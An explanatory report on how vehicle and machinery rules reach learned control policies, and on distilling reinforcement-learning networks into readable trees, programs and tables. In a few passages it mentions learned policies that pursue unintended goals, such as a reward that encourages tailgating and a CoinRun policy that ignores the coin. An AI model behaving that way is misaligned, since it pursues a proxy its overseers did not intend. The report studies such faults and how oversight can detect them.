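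Regulation No. 185 will probably take effect around 30 January 2027, and until then it is legally a draft. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) informed the countries concerned that the regulation would count as adopted after six months, and take effect the same day, unless more than a fifth of them objected. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also expected January 2027, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the date at roughly a month after adoption. The Global Technical Regulation needed only the Forum's vote to be established.

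Both instruments cover systems that perform the whole driving task within a defined operating domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. They exclude driver assistance, where a person has to watch the road throughout. The rules would cover the car-following policy if it were part of a robotaxi's driving system. If a maker sold the same 4,481 parameters as adaptive cruise control, separate and older rules would apply.

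A maker has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Part of the evidence is its safety management system, the auditable procedures it uses to design, change and monitor the product. An auditor might learn who is allowed to change a reward function, who reviews the change and where the old version is stored. This covers how the training record is kept more than what it contains. The company could follow its procedures perfectly and still train the car with a reward function that encourages tailgating, unless someone does the calculation that reveals the problem.

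The maker also submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It goes to the approval authority under the UN Regulation, or to an assessor that the country designates under the Global Technical Regulation. In March 2026 Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the Forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues and summarises vehicle regulations. Makers can therefore argue from whatever evidence suits their technology. One maker might explain its policy mechanism in detail while another relies on test results, and an authority would have to judge both.

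Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a duty to show that every validation method is credible, from simulators to track and road tests. Developers often train and test an RL policy in the same simulator, so this duty can also cover part of the training record. For instance, if the simulator leaves out the real car's braking delay, a comparison with braking on a track would reveal the omission. But the duty concerns tools used for validation, so a developer who trains in one simulator and validates in another may have to show much less about the first.

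Once the cars are on the road, the maker has to monitor them and report critical and significant occurrences to the authority. These include crashes, but authorities could also use warning signs. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such indicators, using a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If a policy had learned to tailgate, an authority that received following distances for a whole fleet could notice well before deaths showed up in the statistics, though it would still have to ask the maker why the cars followed so closely.

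### Wording on AI and explanations

When the rules were adopted, UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the Forum, published a list of the main duties. None is specific to AI, and none requires explaining a single decision. France had raised the transparency of AI during the drafting, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The report also records that the motoring federation FIA preferred supervised learning, the family of methods that includes behavioural cloning, and called this a conservative position when asked why. In December 2025 two industry associations submitted a paper on clarifying a statement about the use of AI, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025).

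Countries have already begun to discuss whether the new rules suit end-to-end systems, in which one network is trained to turn sensor data into a planned path or control command. In October 2026 Japan proposed to identify the problems, consider requirements specific to such systems and then amend the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, Japan acknowledged that these systems can respond flexibly and rely less on detailed maps. It was concerned that outsiders have little insight into how the systems decide, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may not find the root cause of an accident. Changes could take years, since the drafting group has until January 2029 to make final proposals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its mandate.

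In the meantime, authorities will have a guidance document that presents the legal text with explanations and examples. It adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the May draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date, some weeks after the regulation should take effect. The version submitted in November 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers what evidence makers should supply and how a safety case is structured. Such guidance could encourage authorities to ask for a reward function, but it would not itself require makers to provide one.

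British papers from the autumn of 2026 found two further difficulties. One listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack a matching provision on how an authority should assess them. The other considered separate approval of a driving system that a supplier sells to several car makers. An independent audit could then cover all of them, but the supplier might withhold information from the car makers, and legal responsibility would be less clear. This is a problem for a learned policy because the supplier may hold the entire training record while the car maker has only the weights.

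### What the recorders keep

The law is most specific about records of a vehicle's operation. Modern cars can contain two recorders that serve different purposes, but neither necessarily stores the data an investigator would need to replay a learned policy.

An event data recorder saves a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash, including the car's speed, whether the driver was braking and how severe the impact was. The EU has required one in all new cars since July 2024, and UN Regulation No. 160 sets the technical requirements. EU law restricts use of the data to accident research and type approval by national authorities, and the recorder may not store the full vehicle identification number.

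The other device is a data storage system for automated driving, which records whether a person or the system was driving. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, it stores a time-stamped entry when someone switches the lane-keeping system on or off, when that system asks the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 extend this duty to automated driving generally. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft Global Technical Regulation requires that outsiders be able to retrieve the data in standard formats and get the maker's help in interpreting them.

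In the following car, the two older designs would show that automated driving was on, that the car was travelling at 25 m/s and that it began an emergency manoeuvre 1.2 seconds before the crash. Neither has to store the gap to the lead car or the lead car's speed, both of which an investigator needs to recompute the policy's output. A recorder can therefore comply with the older rules without meeting level 2 of the investigators' scale in IEEE's draft standard.

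GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) records changes to the new regulation's data recording specifications between the April text and the final version. Under a proposed mandate, a separate UN group would write event recorder rules for automated vehicles and improve how recorders are triggered and how well they survive fires. Japan has objected to collecting more data simply because cars now can. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it asked for a clearly identified problem and an expected benefit before any new requirement. The objection is reasonable for cameras that film people on the street, but weaker for the following car's four numbers, which take up almost no storage and don't identify anyone.

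### When a retrained policy counts as new

A UN working group on AI is preparing a reference document that covers definitions, uses of AI in regulated safety systems and the existing literature. GlobalAutoRegs expects it to become a formal working document for the Forum's session in June 2027. Later amendments to regulations could use its terms, but the document itself is not a regulation.

Definitions affect how often a maker has to disclose anything. Another UN paper on AI in vehicle safety systems, which names RL among the approaches, takes a strict position. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a policy in such a system does not learn while in use, and retraining produces a new version that must be validated, verified and assessed again before a controlled software update. Under this approach, a developer who slightly changes the following car's reward has to produce new evidence, which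 is consistent with what testing can show about a changed policy.

The Netherlands proposed a different arrangement in October 2026. Makers would run an AI management system covering data, model development, validation and change control, alongside their existing safety and software update systems. The stated advantage is that authorities could avoid special AI tests and would not have to re-approve model updates. This might be the only workable arrangement for a company that retrains every week. But the authority would audit the procedure for checking new versions of the policy, and might never see the results for a particular version. The proposal could improve the training record, but an auditor would need enough access to check at least a sample of individual updates.

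### The EU's approval form and the laboratory on the road

The EU had rules for driverless vehicles four years before the UN Forum voted. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area, vehicles that drive between fixed points, and automated valet parking. A maker applies for type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before the maker sells it. The Commission later amended the regulation, and the consolidated version dates from March 2026, but the details below are from the original wording.

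The application form requires a description of the operating domain, sensors and main functions, a diagram of how the parts connect, the acceptance criteria and the maker's approach to validation. Under the safety concept, the maker outlines the software architecture, for which a block diagram is enough, and describes the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined" (ADS means automated driving system). For a car that follows the one ahead, the maker might write that it trained a network with PPO in a simulator, and the block diagram would show the network as one box between the sensors and the brakes. The entries on the safety concept do not mention a reward function or a discount factor.

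A maker must give the approved software an identification number, which lets an authority tell which version a car was running. The regulation also requires reports on safety in use. It defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar service, so the standard concerns safety results.

Magnus Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, criticises this approach in *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026). Eriksson adds a fourth form of opacity to Burrell's three, the opacity of behaviour that emerges only when a system interacts with an open physical environment. Even someone who understood every weight in the following car could not foresee how other drivers would respond to its braking and what the car would do next. According to Eriksson, the regulation deals with this in three ways. It limits where the system may operate, uses traffic scenarios to test the behaviour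 of the whole system rather than the mechanisms of its components, and relies on road tests and monitoring after approval.

In his view, these measures leave the uncertainty unresolved at approval and move part of the testing onto public roads. Other road users, such as a cyclist beside a newly approved shuttle, become subjects in an open-ended experiment without being asked whether they want to take part.

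The regulation's text largely supports his description. According to its recitals, the assessment relies heavily on traffic scenarios, and because these systems are complex, the maker's documentation needs to supplement the tests. That documentation includes the architecture, so the authority can examine more than how the car drives. But a block diagram reveals very little about how a learned policy works.

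It is harder to say whether this is a failure of regulation. Proving that self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers would take hundreds of millions of miles, so some uncertainty will remain at approval however much the maker discloses. Medicines regulators also monitor drugs after approving them, because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. The comparison supports Eriksson in one respect, though, because patients can usually refuse a new drug. If the public bears part of the risk of testing, there is a good case for showing the public what monitoring finds after approval, but the reports go first to the type-approval authority.

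Vehicle approval generally allows for confidentiality. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a maker hands over a formal documentation package but may keep sensitive analysis on its own premises, open to inspection during the assessment. This lets an expert see material that a company would be unwilling to send to a government office. The approval rules do not give accident investigators or independent researchers the right to inspect this material.

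### Why the AI Act stops short of cars

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has much more demanding transparency rules. Makers of high-risk AI systems have to document the system's general logic, main design choices, training methods and data, and what it is designed to optimise for, which for an RL policy is the reward function. The system must log events automatically and be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output.

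The EU AI Act can classify a learned policy that controls a car's brakes as high-risk, because a failure would endanger people and the vehicle needs outside approval. However, Article 2(2) exempts such a policy from almost all of the Act's requirements. The Act divides product laws into two lists, and the exemption applies to the list that includes the approval of motor vehicles, aircraft and trains. The legislators wanted to avoid adding a second approval procedure to the existing one.

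Instead, the Act amends the vehicle laws. When the Commission writes new technical rules for AI safety components in cars, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, but it can adapt them or decide that existing vehicle rules are sufficient. Until the Commission has written such rules, an authority cannot use the AI Act to demand the following car's reward function. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions covers a separate list of uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, which does not include braking.

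### The United States, Britain and China

The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced that work on performance requirements has begun. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, with planned chapters on safety cases and data recording, and will take comments until July 2027.

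Federal law does require crash reporting. Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance within a set time after learning of them. Before that, NHTSA often found out about such crashes from the news or local police. The agency shortened the list of reportable crashes in 2025, arguing that some types had seldom led to any follow-up. In 2026 it sought approval to continue the collection for another three years. The reports, which are partly public, cover a crash's circumstances and outcome but do not include the network or the data it was trained on.

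A maker that wants to sell a vehicle without a steering wheel may need an exemption from the federal standards. NHTSA can attach conditions to the exemption and adjust them as the system develops. This is the nearest thing to a federal licence, but it applies only to vehicles that do not meet an existing standard. A driverless car with ordinary controls may not need an exemption, even if its policy is opaque.

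Global Technical Regulation No. 26 could change this. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each participating country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of such a regulation. A country that decides against adoption explains its decision to the Forum in writing.

California requires permits to test and deploy self-driving cars. State law also requires a separate recorder that stores the automated system's sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be read-only and kept for three years. They are closer than a list of mode changes to what an investigator of the following car needs, since they should include the gap to the car ahead. Companies must report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which publishes the reports. The recorder is useful only if the company hands over the data,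 as the dispute over Cruise's video showed.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a criminal offence for a company that takes responsibility for how an authorised car drives to withhold safety information from the government or give false information. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. Much depends on secondary legislation, and the government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

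China has adopted a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it was published in July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told a UN session in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation and add more detailed provisions. Another mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, covers data recording for automated driving. European approval does not establish compliance with either standard, so a maker selling in both markets must satisfy two authorities.

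### Robots and the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers industrial arms, warehouse vehicles and many walking robots, but not ordinary cars. Unlike the vehicle rules, it explicitly mentions machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and several of the duties it imposes concern what those machines do and why.

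When software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decision-making. The maker must ensure that these data are kept for one year, and a national authority can obtain them through a reasoned request to check compliance. A separate log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years. For a learned policy, these rules cover the operating record and a small part of the training record. They do not specify whether "data on decision-making" means the inputs and outputs or some account of the computation between them. A maker could log the distance to the vehicle ahead and the braking command and argue that these data meet the requirement.

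The maker has to give more detail in the technical file. If a machine's safety depends on sensor data, the file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits and how it was developed, tested and validated. An authority can also demand the source code or programming logic of safety software if it needs them to check compliance. For a neural network, an authority should ask for the weights as well, though they would be hard to interpret.

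Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why". Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring an explanation of decisions. The explanation is meant for the person working next to the robot, and the rule sets no test for whether it is faithful. A message such as "slowing for obstacle" could come from a display program that has no access to what caused the policy to slow down.

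Most machinery makers assess their own products, but a maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government, if a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function. The body can examine the technical file and the product before sale. Recording and outside assessment therefore both depend on whether the behaviour is self-evolving and performs a safety function.

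Neither condition is entirely clear. The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. A robot that keeps learning in a factory clearly qualifies, but developers usually train an RL policy in simulation and freeze its weights before delivery. A maker could argue that the robot's behaviour does not evolve after that. An authority could reply that the phrase "using machine learning approaches" would mean little if makers could avoid it by freezing the weights, and that the reasons for caution, such as opacity and dependence on data, apply equally to a frozen network. The authority's reading fits the Regulation's purpose better, but the wording allows both.

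The AI Act originally put machinery on its other list of product laws, so an AI safety component that needed outside assessment would also have had to meet the Act's own documentation and logging duties. Machinery makers objected to complying with two overlapping laws. Parliament and the Council reached a compromise in May 2026, which led to the July amendment, and machinery is now treated much like cars. The high-risk duties no longer apply to it directly, and the Commission is to add corresponding safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Whether a robot maker will have to document what its policy optimises for depends on how the Commission writes those requirements. The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties to August 2028 for products that remain directly under the Act.

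### Learned policies outside the safety function

A safety function is a function that carries out a protective measure and could increase a risk if it fails. Suppose an RL policy steers a warehouse robot and sets its speed, up to 2 m/s. A laser scanner with conventional software stops the robot if a person comes within 1.5 metres. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop (0.2 metres before it reacts and 1 metre while braking). The scanner performs the safety function, so the maker can classify the policy as ordinary control. The maker then doesn't need a notified body for the policy or a log of the policy's safety decisions.

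This is often sound engineering. An assessor can check the scanner's arithmetic in a minute but could spend months on the network without reaching a conclusion. The law in effect rewards makers for building safety into the part people can understand.

But the policy still affects risks that the scanner does not cover. For example, it might make the machine corner so fast that a load falls on someone two metres away. A walking robot is a harder case because cutting the power may make it collapse. If it is on a staircase, the policy that keeps it upright may be protecting the people below. The maker decides in its own risk assessment whether balance is then a safety function. If the maker decides that it is not, that decision might not get outside review before sale, and the policy whose behaviour matters most might escape the strictest duties.

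The maker still has to assess the risks of the whole machine and keep a technical file, and if the control system counts as self-evolving, it must not take the robot beyond its defined task and movement space. The maker may also be liable after an injury under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products, including software, placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence to a claimant who has a plausible case, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The order can cover training records and logs whether or not the policy performed a safety function. However, it is available only after someone has been hurt, and only for material that exists.

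| Rule | What it reaches | Who sees it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Procedures behind the training record; mechanism if the safety case uses it; operating record | Approval authority, before approval and in service |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | The same, if a country adopts it | Assessor chosen by that country |
| EU 2022/1426 | Outline of the mechanism; software version; operating record | Approval authority, before approval and in service |
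| EU AI Act, for cars and machinery | Nothing directly; future sector rules may reach all four | Depends on those rules |
| US federal crash reporting | Outcome and circumstances of a crash | NHTSA after a crash; the public in part |
| California | Operating record, including sensor data | State regulator; collision reports are public |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Safety information, with details still to be set | Government and inspectors, once in force |
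| China's mandatory standards | Operating record | Chinese authorities; new types from July 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, learned safety function | Development process; code or logic; operating record; planned actions and reasons where relevant | Notified body before sale; authority on request; operators in use |
| Machinery Regulation, no safety function | General technical file; planned actions and reasons if self-evolving | Authority on request; operators in use |

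## Can the policy itself be made readable?

An authority that obtains the complete control logic of the following car gets 4,481 numbers that its experts cannot interpret. If the maker could provide half a dozen rules instead, an assessor could read them in a minute and object to any that looked dangerous. Such rules are usually written as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs ("is the gap under 50 m?"). Each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds an action. The tests and leaves are the tree's nodes.

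An engineer can use RL to train a decision tree directly, or train a network as usual and then fit a tree to the network's behaviour, which is known as distillation.

### Training a tree directly

RL improves a network by making many small changes to its weights, each of which slightly changes the actions. But moving a decision tree's threshold from 50 m to 49.9 m has no effect on most trips, so the results seldom show which direction is better.

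Older direct methods did badly as a result. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried one on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole. After 200,000 practice runs, the tree it produced scored 104 out of 200.

Newer methods use trees that the training algorithm can adjust gradually. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) trains such trees for driving with standard RL algorithms. It argues that explaining single decisions is not enough to avoid collisions, and that a tree shows the behaviour of the whole policy. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) makes the same case for robots. Training the tree directly is attractive because it leaves no separate network whose behaviour might differ from the tree's.

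### Copying a network with VIPER

Bastani and colleagues chose distillation instead. Their algorithm, VIPER, would work like this for the following car:

1. The network drives a number of trips. The engineer records every state and the action the network took, and fits a first tree to these records.
2. The tree drives the next trips. For every state it gets into, the engineer looks up what the network would have done there.
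3. She adds these states to all the earlier records and draws a new training set from them, in which states where a wrong action is costly appear more often.
4. She fits a new tree to this set with a standard algorithm and goes back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, she keeps the tree that performed best.

A cloned policy's mistakes can lead it into states that its training data doesn't cover. Letting the tree drive during data collection solves this problem. If the tree follows the car ahead too closely and reaches states the network never visited, the next training set includes the actions the network would take to recover.

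The weight that decides how often a state appears is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the return if the car takes action a now and follows the network's policy afterwards. V(s) is the estimated return if the car follows the policy from the start, so w(s) is the return it would lose by taking the worst action in that state. Suppose the car is 80 m behind another car and travelling at the same speed. The estimated return might be 50 for the best action and 49.8 for the worst, which gives a weight of 0.2. Now suppose the car is 12 m behind and closing at 8 m/s. If braking and acceleration are both limited to 3 m/s², a tenth of a second of full acceleration makes a collision unavoidable. If the estimated return is 40 for braking and −60 for accelerating, the weight is 100, and this state is 500 times as likely as the first to enter the training set.

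A network trained with PPO does not output Q, so VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action. It treats a strong preference for one action as a sign that choosing another would be much worse. To apply the formula, the engineer would also have to divide the car's range of accelerations into a short list.

Bastani and colleagues prove that this weighting limits how much return the copy can lose, but the proof assumes a kind of learning algorithm that does not exist for decision trees, so the evidence for trees is experimental. In the video game Pong, VIPER ran 80 rounds of ten games and produced a tree with 769 nodes that scored a perfect 21, as the network did. An older algorithm that treats all states alike needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. On cart-pole, a tree with three nodes (one test and two actions) scored a perfect 200.

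### What the trees made it possible to prove

VIPER was designed more to let computers check policies than to let people read them. Within each leaf of a decision tree, the action is constant or given by a simple linear formula. If the machine's movement is also linear, a standard solver can search all states at once for one that leads to failure.

Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. VIPER's tree for the game had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from this position, so the fault was introduced when the network was copied into a tree, though the network may have had other faults that nobody found. From this example,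 the team identified a clearly bad action in the tree and added one test at the top to override it. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

A 31-node tree is small enough to print on a page, but it took a solver to find the fault in one that had perfect scores. Reading the tree then helped in working out the repair.

The other proofs were narrower. The team proved that a cart-pole tree copied from a network keeps the pole up for the first ten time steps, using a simplified model of the motion. They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle back into balance after a disturbance. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, so they copied another three-node tree from a conventional controller and proved that it is stable for small disturbances, again using an approximation of the motion. They had no equations for the original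 Pong, so they could only calculate how far the inputs could shift before the tree changed its action. This took under three seconds per state, while a tool for checking neural networks took up to eleven minutes on a comparable network and ran out of time on one state in five.

### Five rules for the following car

A distilled tree for the following car might look like this. It uses the gap and the closing speed, which is the car's own speed minus the lead car's.

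| Rule | Closing speed | Gap | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 4 m/s | Under 50 m | −3.0 m/s² |
| 2 | Above 4 m/s | 50 m or more | −0.5 m/s² |
| 3 | 4 m/s or less | Under 15 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 4 | 4 m/s or less | 15 m to under 35 m | 0 |
| 5 | 4 m/s or less | 35 m or more | +1.0 m/s² |

An engineer can immediately see that no rule uses the car's own speed. Under rule 4, the car will stay 15 m behind another even at 30 m/s, a time gap of half a second. She can object to this before anyone drives the car, just as she could object to T = 0.3 in the hand-written formula.

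Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s and a stationary car is 80 m ahead. The network brakes at 2.6 m/s², which would stop the car with three metres to spare. The tree applies rule 2 and brakes at only 0.5 m/s². It doesn't brake fully until 50 m, which is too late to stop, and it hits the stationary car at about 30 km/h. Rule 2 brakes too gently because its leaf holds an average over its training states, and most of those involved a lead car that was only slightly slower, for which gentle braking is right. VIPER's weights make such an error less likely because they increase the share of urgent states in the training set.

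Another fault is harder to see because each rule looks sensible on its own. If the car is 45 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s, rule 1 makes it brake as hard as it can. After less than half a second, the closing speed is below 4 m/s and rule 5 makes it accelerate until rule 1 applies again. The car keeps switching between the two until the gap falls below 35 m. Control engineers call this chattering, and it is a common risk when a tree with a few fixed outputs replaces a network whose output varies smoothly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) tests for it. Its depth-limited tree matched the original network's 100 per cent success rate on the task the network had learned.

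Better inputs would fix both faults. The deceleration needed to match the speed of the car ahead before reaching it is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. This is 2.5 m/s² for the stationary car and under 0.3 m/s² for the slightly slower one, so a single test of this value distinguishes them. How short a tree can be therefore depends heavily on the inputs an engineer chooses.

A readable copy can also be a linear policy, which rates each action by multiplying every input by a constant and adding up the results. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) distils networks into such policies. Like VIPER, its method gives more weight to decisions that matter for the return, but it needs only a fixed set of recorded runs. On a pendulum task with 100 possible actions, the method gave higher and steadier scores than plain copying. On a task where small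 errors did little harm, plain copying was good enough.

Their method does not yet handle continuous actions such as the following car's acceleration. If it did, the best linear copy of a policy might be a = 0.1g − 0.55v + 0.4u − 0.5, which is the hand-written formula with its terms rearranged. An engineer could work out from it that the policy aims for a time gap of 1.5 seconds plus 5 m. But a linear formula has the same slope everywhere, so it could not represent a policy that brakes gently at long range and very hard in an emergency. Dispoto and colleagues name this lack of flexibility as the method's main limitation.

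### Short programs for a racing car

A program can express more than a decision tree of the same length because it can do arithmetic and use past measurements. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The programs use 29 sensor readings to control steering and acceleration.

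The researchers first trained a network with RL. They also wrote a template that allowed only programs that switch between PID controllers, which are standard in industry and respond to the current error, its recent sum and its rate of change. The search for a program tried short ones first and tuned their constants to match the network's actions. As in VIPER, the program then drove, the network supplied the right actions for the states the program reached, and the search continued until the reward stopped improving. Without the template, or without the network's actions for those states, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a lap.

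One of the resulting acceleration programs fits on three lines. It sets the target engine speed to 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and to 0.40 otherwise. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors, and a reader can see which ones. If the policy that ran past the coin in CoinRun had been a program like this, with the coin's position among its possible inputs, a reader would have noticed that the program never used it.

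The program's condition is questionable because it will hardly ever be true. "Almost exactly" means within 0.001 of the centre line, on a scale where the edges of the track are at −1 and 1, which is less than a centimetre on a track 15 m wide. On the easier of the two training tracks, programs without any conditions were only 0.04 seconds slower per lap.

The readable program was slower than the network. On the easier track, the network's lap took 54.27 seconds and the program's took 61.56. On the harder track, the program took 45 per cent longer, at 158.87 seconds to the network's 109.66. But when Verma and colleagues tested both on four new tracks, the program finished all four, while the network crashed on every one.

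The program may have finished the test tracks because it drove more slowly, rather than because readable policies cope better with new situations. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* by training new networks with half the reward for speed. Of the networks that learned to complete the easier training track, 76 per cent also completed one of its test tracks and 69 per cent completed the other. All of those that learned to complete the harder training track also completed its test tracks, and their lap times on the training track were still faster than the program's.

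Their result is also mixed, since only 13 of 30 networks learned the easier track and only 4 of 15 learned the harder one. It still shows that a network can transfer to new tracks if its reward does not push it to drive at the limit. Rajabpour and colleagues agree that the programs are easier to understand and check, so the case for the programs has to rest on those advantages.

Verma and colleagues proved some properties of their programs. One proof shows that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the acceleration command cannot jump by more than 0.49. Another shows that the steering command stays between about −101 and 101. This bound is useless in TORCS because the simulator cuts off steering commands at far smaller values.

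### A gear-shift table from Bosch and Fraunhofer

The clearest industrial example is gear selection in an automatic transmission. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler et al., 2025), engineers from Fraunhofer Austria, Bosch and other institutions trained networks with PPO to choose the gear based on vehicle speed, engine speed and accelerator pedal position. The reward penalised fuel use and any deviation from a prescribed speed.

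The engineers did not want to put a network into the car, because the standard for automotive software, ISO 26262, makes no provision for machine learning. Manufacturers use look-up tables instead. The engineers first tried to learn such a table directly with RL, but each entry had to be learned separately and someone had to choose the table's divisions in advance. They then distilled the network into a table. Because the network had only three inputs, they could run it on a grid of a million states, fit a decision tree to its outputs and convert the tree into a table.

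The smallest tree that beat the existing controller made at most three comparisons per decision. It used two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, so it can be written as a table of 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. In simulation, the car travelled 46.50 miles per gallon with the network, 40.88 with the table and 38.76 with the existing controller. The table kept a little over a quarter of the network's improvement, but it followed the prescribed speed better, with no violations, while the network and the existing controller had eight each.

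One entry in the table stood out to the engineers. At higher vehicle speeds with light pressure on the pedal, the table selected eighth gear at every engine speed except the highest, where it selected fifth but the network had stayed in eighth. Nobody could correct a single gear choice like this by hand in the network's weights, but Laflamme and colleagues suggest that a control engineer could change the table entry to 8 and test again.

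The study also shows that a policy's faults can be hard to see even in a readable table. The reward did not penalise frequent gear changes, and the learned policies shifted much more often than the existing controller, which would annoy the driver and wear out the transmission. No single entry reveals this, so someone has to run the car or notice that the reward function lacks the penalty. The result also comes from one tree, chosen because it did well on the driving cycle used for training. On other cycles, trees of this size generally used more fuel than the networks and varied more. The team has not yet tested the table in a real vehicle.

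### How large a tree can anyone read?

There is no agreed limit on how large a policy can be and still be readable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the psychological rule of thumb that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits its trees to 16 leaves to keep them interpretable. Laflamme and colleagues decline to name a threshold and leave the balance to each application.

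VIPER's tree for Pong has 384 tests and 385 leaves, far beyond any of these limits. Its tree for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 9,757 nodes, with more tests than the following car's network has parameters. Nobody would get an overview of that policy by reading it. A crash investigator would still find such a tree useful, because she needs only the tests that led to one action, about nine in a balanced tree with 385 leaves. A large tree can thus provide good decision explanations even if its policy mechanism as a whole is as hard to grasp as a network's.

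An engineer can also shrink a tree after distillation. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes parts of the tree step by step and measures how much reward the policy loses with each cut. The paper cites works from 2014 and 2017 for its claim that people consistently find trees easier to interpret than networks. The claim is plausible for small trees, but those works do not test whether an assessor can find a dangerous rule in a driving policy.

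### Cameras and other raw inputs

All these examples use inputs that already mean something, such as a gap, an engine speed or the position of a ball. Bastani and colleagues' Pong network worked from images, but their tree used positions and velocities extracted from those images. Verma and colleagues left camera input to future work. A tree trained directly on camera images would contain tests such as "is pixel 4,312 brighter than 0.6?", which people could read but not evaluate.

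A network could find the objects and a decision tree could decide what to do about them, but this would make only the decisions readable, not the object detection. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* proposes this design for self-driving cars, so that auditors could verify why a car braked, but has not tried it. A clear braking rule would not have helped in the Tempe crash, because it would have received the same wrong classifications and predicted paths.

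### How much performance is lost

| Task | Network | Readable policy | Size of readable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (reward) | 200 | 200 | 3 nodes |
| Pong (points) | 21 | 21 | 769 nodes |
| Half-cheetah (reward) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 nodes |
| TORCS, easier track (lap time) | 54.27 s | 61.56 s | Short program |
| TORCS, harder track (lap time) | 109.66 s | 158.87 s | Short program |
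| Gear shifting (miles per gallon) | 46.50 | 40.88 | 30 table entries |

On cart-pole, a readable policy performs as well as a network. For half-cheetah, the tree earns only 4 per cent less reward than the network, but it is unreadable. The policies for racing and gear shifting are readable but perform clearly worse than the networks. Laflamme and colleagues measured this trade-off most thoroughly, with 34 networks and trees of many sizes. The trees reliably matched the networks' fuel economy once they could apply about nine tests per decision, but trees that deep produce a much larger table.

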